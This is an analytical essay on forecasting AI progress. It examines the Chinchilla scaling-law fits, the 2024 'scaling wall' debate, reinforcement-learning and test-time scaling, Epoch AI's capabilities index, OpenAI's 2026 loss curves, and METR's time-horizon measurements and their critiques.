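The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, it gives

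1.69 + 0.0382 + 0.0856 ≈ 1.814

The loss falls by 0.123, which means the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. This requires about a hundred times as much computation, because the computation needed is roughly 6 × N × D.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from one of the original graphs and got a different fit. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents made the published formula even worse. The new values were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which reduce the gain from the same step to 0.088.

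| Parameters and data | Loss, 2022 values | Loss, 2024 values |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 times each | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 100 times each | 1.752 | 1.848 |
| 1,000 times each | 1.722 | 1.831 |
| Unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

Diminishing returns are part of this law. With the 2022 values, the three steps lower the loss by 0.123, 0.061 and 0.031, and each step takes a hundred times as much computing as the one before. A company that used a hundred times more computing for half the previous improvement would therefore be exactly on the curve.

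A shortage of data could slow progress sharply even if the scaling law holds. If a company made Chinchilla ten times bigger but found no more text, only the law's size term would shrink, and the loss would fall by 0.045 instead of the 0.123 expected if the data also grew tenfold. Under the same law, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85.

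### What would count as a departure

Three kinds of result would be real departures:

- **Loss above the curve.** A model of known size, trained on a known amount of data, ends with a higher loss than smaller models had led its makers to expect.
- **A break in slope.** Loss keeps falling, but multiplying the computing by ten starts to buy much less (or much more) than it used to, and this persists over several models.
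- **Loss without skill.** Loss falls as predicted, but the models stop getting better at anything people want from them.

Even with full information, it would be hard to interpret a frontier model's loss that was above the curve, because the cause might be an inaccurate formula rather than a slowdown in AI. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training data and a loss of 1.886 would have made well under half of the expected improvement according to the formula's 2022 values. It would be exactly on target according to the 2024 values, which came from the same experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that Chinchilla's formula predicts the loss of larger models poorly, and that the errors grow with the gap in training compute between the models used to fit the formula and the model being predicted.

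Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model departs from a scaling law, because they would need to know its size, amount of training data and loss, and the leading companies rarely publish any of these. When press reports said in 2024 that scaling had stopped working, readers could not check whether a model had missed its predicted loss, had met it but still disappointed people, or had been too small to test the law.

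### From loss to skill

The formula predicts loss, but people want AGI for its skills. Most of the disagreement is about how lower loss translates into skill. Someone who accepts every number in the table can still believe that the next 0.1 reduction in loss will produce a good research assistant, or that it will produce slightly more fluent prose.

Small changes in loss can matter a great deal. Suppose a task takes a hundred steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes about 5% of such tasks, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes about 37%. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine learning, the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 thought of pretraining as compression. On this view, a model can predict unseen text only by finding structure in the world, so a small reduction in loss can produce a large change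 in behaviour.

But the connection between loss and capability can be loose. Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, which would raise its loss, but hardly anyone would miss the lost ability.

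Researchers have had some success in predicting test scores directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple power law links the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks when the ratio of data to parameters is fixed. This helps companies plan their next model but is less useful for judging how hard AGI is. The method needs a benchmark on which models already score some points, and nobody has one for most of the skills in dispute.

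Little was known in advance about what models would be able to do at a given loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI measured these on different text from Chinchilla's, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. Between GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, and the model that produced new mathematics, loss fell by only about 0.23, which means the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,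 remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### The wall of late 2024

In November 2024 the press reported that new models at several leading companies had improved less than hoped. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had done much to promote scaling, said that the gains from bigger pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that there was no wall, but neither man's statement gave a number or a date.

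A few weeks later, Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a slow and a fast scenario in more specific terms. In the slow scenario, the articles about a wall are right in the sense that simply scaling data and model size, which drove progress from 2018 to 2023, "sputters out". Good training data becomes too hard to find, and larger models become too hard to justify. A larger generation of models still arrives in 2025 or 2026, but it is a smaller leap than GPT-3 to GPT-4, and perhaps smaller than GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. One sign of the fast scenario is a larger model, preferably by the end of 2025, that is impressive on many fronts at once and at least as big a leap as GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

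GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the obvious test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, a gain of 11.4 points in two years. The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 13.2 points measured from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 8.0 points measured from the November 2023 version, so which step was larger depends on the version used. GPT-4.5's result therefore fell in the narrow range between Newman's scenarios and could be read as evidence for either.

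GPT-4.5 scored about two points above the trend for models that answer without written reasoning, so it did well by the standard of earlier models. But reasoning models were already better. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and even o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, had scored 136.6. A company deciding where to invest next had a clear reason to choose reasoning.

The cleanest comparison comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained model, less than four weeks later. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch's index and R1 scores 139.7. Reinforcement learning, and the longer answers it taught the model to write, added 6.6 points with no further pretraining. At the pace of earlier models, a gain of that size would have taken more than a year.

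OpenAI's loss figures later showed the same pattern. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

The reports that scaling had hit a wall were partly right about pretraining at OpenAI, but the people who inferred that AI was about to slow down were wrong. GPT-4.5's lower loss is evidence against the strictest version of the claim, that a bigger model would no longer predict text better.

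### How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale

If progress had moved to reinforcement learning, the next thing to ask was whether that would run out too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves as its training continues:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computing spent, R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. It solves 40% of the problems at C_mid, 56% with ten times as much computing, and 59.6% with a hundred times as much. The researchers tested their formula on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip),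 and the result closely matched the prediction.

Reinforcement learning is predictable, which helps with planning, but the implications for short timelines are mixed. Each recipe has a ceiling, and a company that keeps spending on the same recipe will reach it. The paper also reports that methods that look better in small experiments can turn out worse in large ones. However, each ceiling is specific to a recipe and a set of problems, and a harder set would produce a new curve.

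*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to next-token prediction and found that accuracy rose with compute along a power law. The measurements covered only a twelvefold range, from 100 to 1,200 training steps, so they show little about what would happen at a thousand times the scale.

Companies can also use more computing when a model answers a question. On the ARC-AGI test described earlier, 172 times as much computing raised o3's score by about 12 points. Epoch AI's index allows a rough check of this effect in later models, because OpenAI sells "Pro" versions that think for longer.

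| Model | Standard | Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Newer models seem to make better use of extra thinking. At the index's recent pace, GPT-5.5 Pro was about eleven weeks ahead of the standard GPT-5.5, while GPT-5 Pro was about one week ahead of the standard GPT-5. However, the uncertainty on each score is larger than most of the Pro versions' gains, and OpenAI may have changed how much extra computing a Pro version uses.

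### What the aggregate indices show

Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year before that. An earlier Epoch analysis dated a 90% acceleration to April 2024. The date depends on the method, but neither analysis appears to show a slowdown after the reports that scaling had hit a wall.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of progress by checking how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as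 well, so the data cannot show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that companies had not trained their models for these limits, and noted that it had only a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The results so far are therefore consistent with the sceptical prediction that reasoning models would help only with checkable problems.

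*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, splits the index by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, when it began to catch up with OpenAI and pass it. Anthropic may have got the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later, though someone looking only at Anthropic might conclude that AI agents had begun to speed up its research.

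The recent rise looks steeper on Anthropic's own version of the index. METR fitted a trend of 29 points a year to that version in a November 2026 report on the company. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Readers cannot easily choose between these accounts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Globaia's summary of the report.

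### The loss curves of 2026

OpenAI's publication showed that pretraining loss had begun to fall faster, a possibility few people had been discussing in 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

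Something other than a breakthrough may explain the shape of the graph. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that it might come from how OpenAI made the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubted this but mentioned a related concern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and the graph may not correct for that. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so an uncorrected graph would not have shown real progress in 2024.

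The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested that the steep slope comes from OpenAI clearing a backlog and should flatten once the backlog is gone. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model code-named Spud, finished around March 2026, brought two years of research into use at once. OpenAI then had plenty of spare computing power for a few quick increases in scale.

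OpenAI's steep and flat slopes don't show whether the scaling law held, because the graph's horizontal axis shows dates rather than training computation. A flat stretch could mean that more computing had stopped helping, or that OpenAI had not used more. Raschka said he would love to see the same plot with training computation on that axis. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) followed in December with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, noted that companies rarely share such data and that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

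The figures show that loss and skill can improve at very different rates. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed while their score on Epoch's index rose by 27 points. In 2026 the loss fell seven times faster than before, but the index stayed on its earlier trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in a research note that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts a single next token, while the index measures what it can work out over thousands of tokens. A company could therefore improve one for two years and then the other. METR presented this as a hypothesis. Another possibility is that the index's benchmarks are too easy to detect what changed in 2026, such as the new mathematics.

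### Whether anyone could have been wrong

The claim that "scaling has hit a wall" was too vague to be proved wrong. If it meant that bigger models had stopped predicting text better, GPT-4.5 counts against it. If it meant that pretraining had become a poor investment, it fairly described OpenAI's next year but not 2026. If it meant that AI progress would slow, every index that changed showed it speeding up. People still make the claim. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reported on 10 November that Stanford's hundred-year study of AI described scaling as hitting limits, twelve days before OpenAI published its loss curve.

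The claim that "there is no wall" was no more precise. Its defenders could point to reasoning models as proof that scaling continued, even though the press reports had been about scaling pretraining. If reasoning models had failed, the defenders could have said that the next big pretraining run would settle the matter.

Newman's version was much better because he specified a kind of model, a size of improvement and a date, but it still depended on a comparison with GPT-3.5 that nobody had defined. It was also a weak test of how near AGI is, because a slowdown in pretraining was to be expected in both his slow and fast scenarios. Even in the fast scenario, most of the gains come from machine-generated data, better training methods and longer thinking, rather than from ever-larger models.

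Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, which allows two sharper tests. The first is how soon the loss falls that far from 0.76. It would take about five or six months at the 2026 slope and about three years at the older slope, so the date would show whether gw's backlog has cleared. The second is whether the capabilities appear, which can't be tested until "transformative" is defined. Pachocki has also proposed that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better. If they do agree, a flat curve will be evidence of that policy rather than of a limit to scaling.

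The trend in Epoch AI's index offers a simpler test. If it continues, the best score at the end of 2026 will be about 170, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. If scores instead rise from June's record of 162.5 at the pace seen before reasoning models, the best will be only about 166. A best score below 166 would be the first real sign in this index of the slowdown that people announced in 2024.

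## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon, one of the measures that the expert panel had to forecast, expresses the length of tasks a model can complete in terms of a skilled person's working time. This unit is more familiar than a score on Epoch AI's index, where a 162 doesn't show what work a model can do. In March 2025, METR found that the longest 50% horizon of any model (the length of task it completes half the time) had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters, including the AI 2027 group, soon began to extend the trend to tasks that take a month or a year.

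### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The method has four steps.

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that stops one very slow attempt from dominating.
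2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. The lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the agent's 50% and 80% time horizons.

The tasks range from seconds to about 30 hours.

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
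| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

The curve in step 3 is logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises:

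ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is higher for abler agents, and β sets how much harder a task gets each time its length doubles. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, which makes the 80% horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% ones. That implies a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by a little under half. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the formula gives these chances:

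| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 5 minutes | 99% |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again therefore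 helps less than it would if every task had a 50% chance of success, but a firm that knows which tasks an agent can do could rely on it for those.

### From seven months to under four

By the summer of 2025, the horizon had already been used to test a dated prediction. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably compelling arguments that progress would be very fast that year as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, in which case the horizon might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. The doubling time for 2025 was about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up, but not by much. Claude Opus 4.6 reached eight hours about six months after GPT-5's release.

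In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The table shows 50% horizons on both sets of tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | First task set | Version 1.1 | 95% interval (version 1.1) |
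|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, which made the recent trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

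The intervals widen because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its limit is. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to over a year of progress even at the recent pace. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, estimated at 16 hours or more with a wide interval, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month later METR (2026) ran the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put any upper limit on the model's ability. The results were consistent both with progress roughly on trend and with faster progress.

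METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used a new set of tasks, some estimated to take people far longer than any in the original set. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

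A simple check gives about the same pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of one hour, and GPT-6 Astra came out 19 months later with a horizon of about 40 hours. That is 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. The old seven-month trend would have produced a horizon of only about 6.6 hours. The two horizons were measured on different tasks, so the agreement may be partly luck. The check also suggests that growth has been fast for some time, rather than speeding up again during 2026.

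If the usual ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours means an 80% horizon of about eight hours. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected AI to reach that level in 2030.

### What the two rates imply

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. An increase from 40 hours to 2,000 hours (roughly a year of full-time work) is fiftyfold, or 5.6 doublings.

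| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in a year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| From 40 hours to a work month (167 hours) | 14 months | 7 months |
| From 40 hours to a work year (2,000 hours) | 40 months | 20 months |
| To a work year at 80% reliability | 56 months | 29 months |

Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, AI would be able to complete year-long tasks around May 2028 at the fast rate and around the end of 2029 at the slow one. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. At either rate, AI would now reach them in 2027.

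Errors in the measured horizon affect forecasts less than errors in its growth rate. If the true horizon were a tenth of the measured one, every date would slip by 3.3 doublings, which is a year at the fast rate. Being wrong about the rate would delay year-long tasks by 20 months, and longer tasks by more. Evidence that the horizon grows more slowly on the work that matters therefore weakens the case for short timelines more than evidence that the measured horizon is too high.

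### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra's median was higher, at 24 hours, because the recent trend might be faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

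On 5 March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate alone was a poor reason to retract the forecast, since its interval began at 5.3 hours, about the same as Opus 4.5's horizon, and Cotra did not take it literally. She relied more on the results behind it. Of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had completed 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents elsewhere had also written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She guessed that the horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure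 it.

The November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. It comes from different tasks, and if the 3.6-month trend held, the best horizon would reach nearly 80 hours by the end of December. So she was right to abandon the January median, though she may have overcorrected.

Cotra also wondered whether the idea of a time horizon still makes sense for tasks of several weeks. METR counts something as a long task only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. Fixing one bug is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller ones. If that is true of most long projects, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any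 size, with some managing the others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

This makes the last rows of the table above less certain. The step from 80 hours to 2,000 may be much easier than 4.6 doublings would suggest, or it may be harder because it depends on a kind of planning that no task in METR's earlier sets required.

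### Whether human time measures difficulty

The forecast for year-long tasks assumes that every doubling of length is equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's own data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced METR's straight line with a curve that could bend to fit the data. They also estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, to compare it with the time humans need to complete the task.

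The relation was close to a straight line overall, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's graph. The new curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the old one did, on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried.

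Most of the improvement was in six systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each system that does not have to be converted into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's graph therefore seems to track a real ability, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

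Their warning about longer tasks matters more for forecasts of AGI. There is no prior reason to expect the straight line to continue past 30 hours, where their data ends. If it flattens, as Cotra's argument about splitting up projects would suggest, horizons could jump from weeks to years with little real improvement. If it steepens, perhaps because long projects need more judgement, the horizon could grow more slowly while the underlying ability kept rising at the same pace. In either case, a forecaster who watched only the horizon could misjudge progress.

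The human times may also be unreliable. METR treats each one as exact, although it had no usable human timing for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. In the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 human attempts on the largest group of tasks succeeded, and METR left the failures out of its averages. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included.

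| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Treat human times as uncertain | Intervals widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 either way |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At the recent pace, even the factor of 2.3 would shift a forecast by about four months.

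ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for it. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than the graph shows. The check also used METR's existing tasks. When METR changed the tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, so the choice of tasks seems to matter more than errors in timing people on them.

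### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are as tidy as those of most benchmarks, and a program could score every task in the sets it used until May 2026. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work. The people it times are skilled but new to the project. In the 2025 paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. If that ratio applied to GPT-6 Astra, work that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider about two to eight.

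Kwa and colleagues tested whether messiness also slowed progress. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as whether the task is novel or the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. METR later found similar growth in other fields, including mathematics and self-driving, though from very different starting levels. If messiness only divides the horizon by a constant, it delays AGI by a fixed period. But a program could mark even the messier tasks, and Kwa and colleagues said that their experiments could detect only large differences between trends.

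In 2025, Thomas Kwa guessed that AI time horizons would double every three to four months on tidy tasks like METR's, while ability on more realistic tasks would follow the long-term rate of doubling every seven months. A commenter in the discussion thread *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* used these guesses to estimate when AGI would arrive. At the faster rate, month-long tasks were about two years away, and adding two more years to get from there to AGI gave 2029. The slower rate added another two years. Kwa's guess about tidy tasks has held up well. If his guess about realistic tasks is also right, the ratio between the two horizons triples every year, because the horizon on tidy tasks grows tenfold while the other grows 3.3-fold.

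The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that companies' own records show such a gap. He compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies with METR-style horizons, which he estimated from the same models' scores on Epoch AI's index. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the factor stayed at 33, OpenAI's internal horizon would trail the METR-style one by about 18 months at the recent doubling time. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, which would mean the gap is growing.

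METR did not measure the horizons on one side of Naam's comparison, and four months at one company is a short period for estimating a trend. Naam answers several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would lower an 80% horizon in particular. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80%. On METR's usual curve, that would cut the horizon roughly in half, leaving most of the 33-fold gap unexplained.

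The gap looks wider at 80% than it would at 50%. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon at OpenAI of about 12 minutes. With METR's usual slope, an agent with that horizon would complete about 28% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Success seems to fall more slowly with length on real work than on METR's tasks. The agents fail fairly often even on short jobs, presumably for reasons mostly unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or missing context. Nguyen and Fithian cite research from April 2026 that found the same pattern across a broad range of economically useful tasks, where human time was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. If failures depend so little on length, the horizon could double several times without much reduction in the failures that stop firms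 from relying on AI.

### Tasks that need judgement

Besides longer tasks, METR's November update included some that no program could mark, chosen because they resemble parts of AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

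Other evaluators had seen similar failures. In June METR saw Mythos 5 make poor choices on an open-ended research task about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On the research tasks, models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. A model that cannot tell which of two pieces of work is better will struggle to improve its own, so this weakness could hold back long projects even if the model can do each step.

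The result on designing evaluations is striking but hard to interpret, because a score of zero on a pass-or-fail standard can hide steady improvement, as the ARC-AGI scores did before they rose sharply. It would also help to know how often METR finds a capable person's first design useful, since it presumably rejects many human ideas too.

The usual explanation for the split is that reinforcement learning needs answers that are easy to check. A choice of research direction is hard to check because it may take months to find out whether it was a good one.

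Several people with longer timelines predicted something like this. Narayanan, Kapoor and Erdil had all doubted that benchmark scores measure useful work, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the November results didn't surprise him, though he welcomed the more creative tests. The split is also evidence for Newman's slow scenario, because in his fast one reasoning skill spreads beyond mathematics and code. But none of these views predicted that horizons on checkable tasks would grow tenfold in a year, and anyone who expected that growth to level off by now was wrong.

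People with short timelines had expected the growth, and most had allowed for some split, as AI 2027's benchmarks-and-gaps method did. Cotra wrote in March that AI systems still seemed worse than human researchers at "research judgment" and creativity, and she gave only a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. So the split favours long timelines only modestly. For example, if someone with long timelines would have given a 90% chance that models would fail at these tasks in 2026, and someone with short timelines 60%, the likelihood ratio is 1.5.

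However, the choice of tasks makes the result harder for the short-timeline side to dismiss. Kokotajlo could discount failures at video games because playing them is not AI research, but designing evaluations is. If such work turns out to be a large part of AI research, the loop he expects cannot start until AI can do it.

The two sides disagree more about how long the split between checkable work and judgement will last. METR can test this by giving the same judgement tasks to each new generation of models. If the fast trend continues, the horizon for checkable tasks will pass a work month around spring 2027. If METR's researchers find a fair share of the models' evaluation designs useful by then, judgement was probably only lagging behind. If they still find none useful, it will be much harder to argue that skill at checkable work carries over to work that needs judgement.

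## The AI 2027 scenario and its published grades

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues joined the time-horizon trend to several others and told a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. It runs from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, by which time AI surpasses people at every task. The authors wanted others to be able to check the story, so they attached dates and numbers to much of it:

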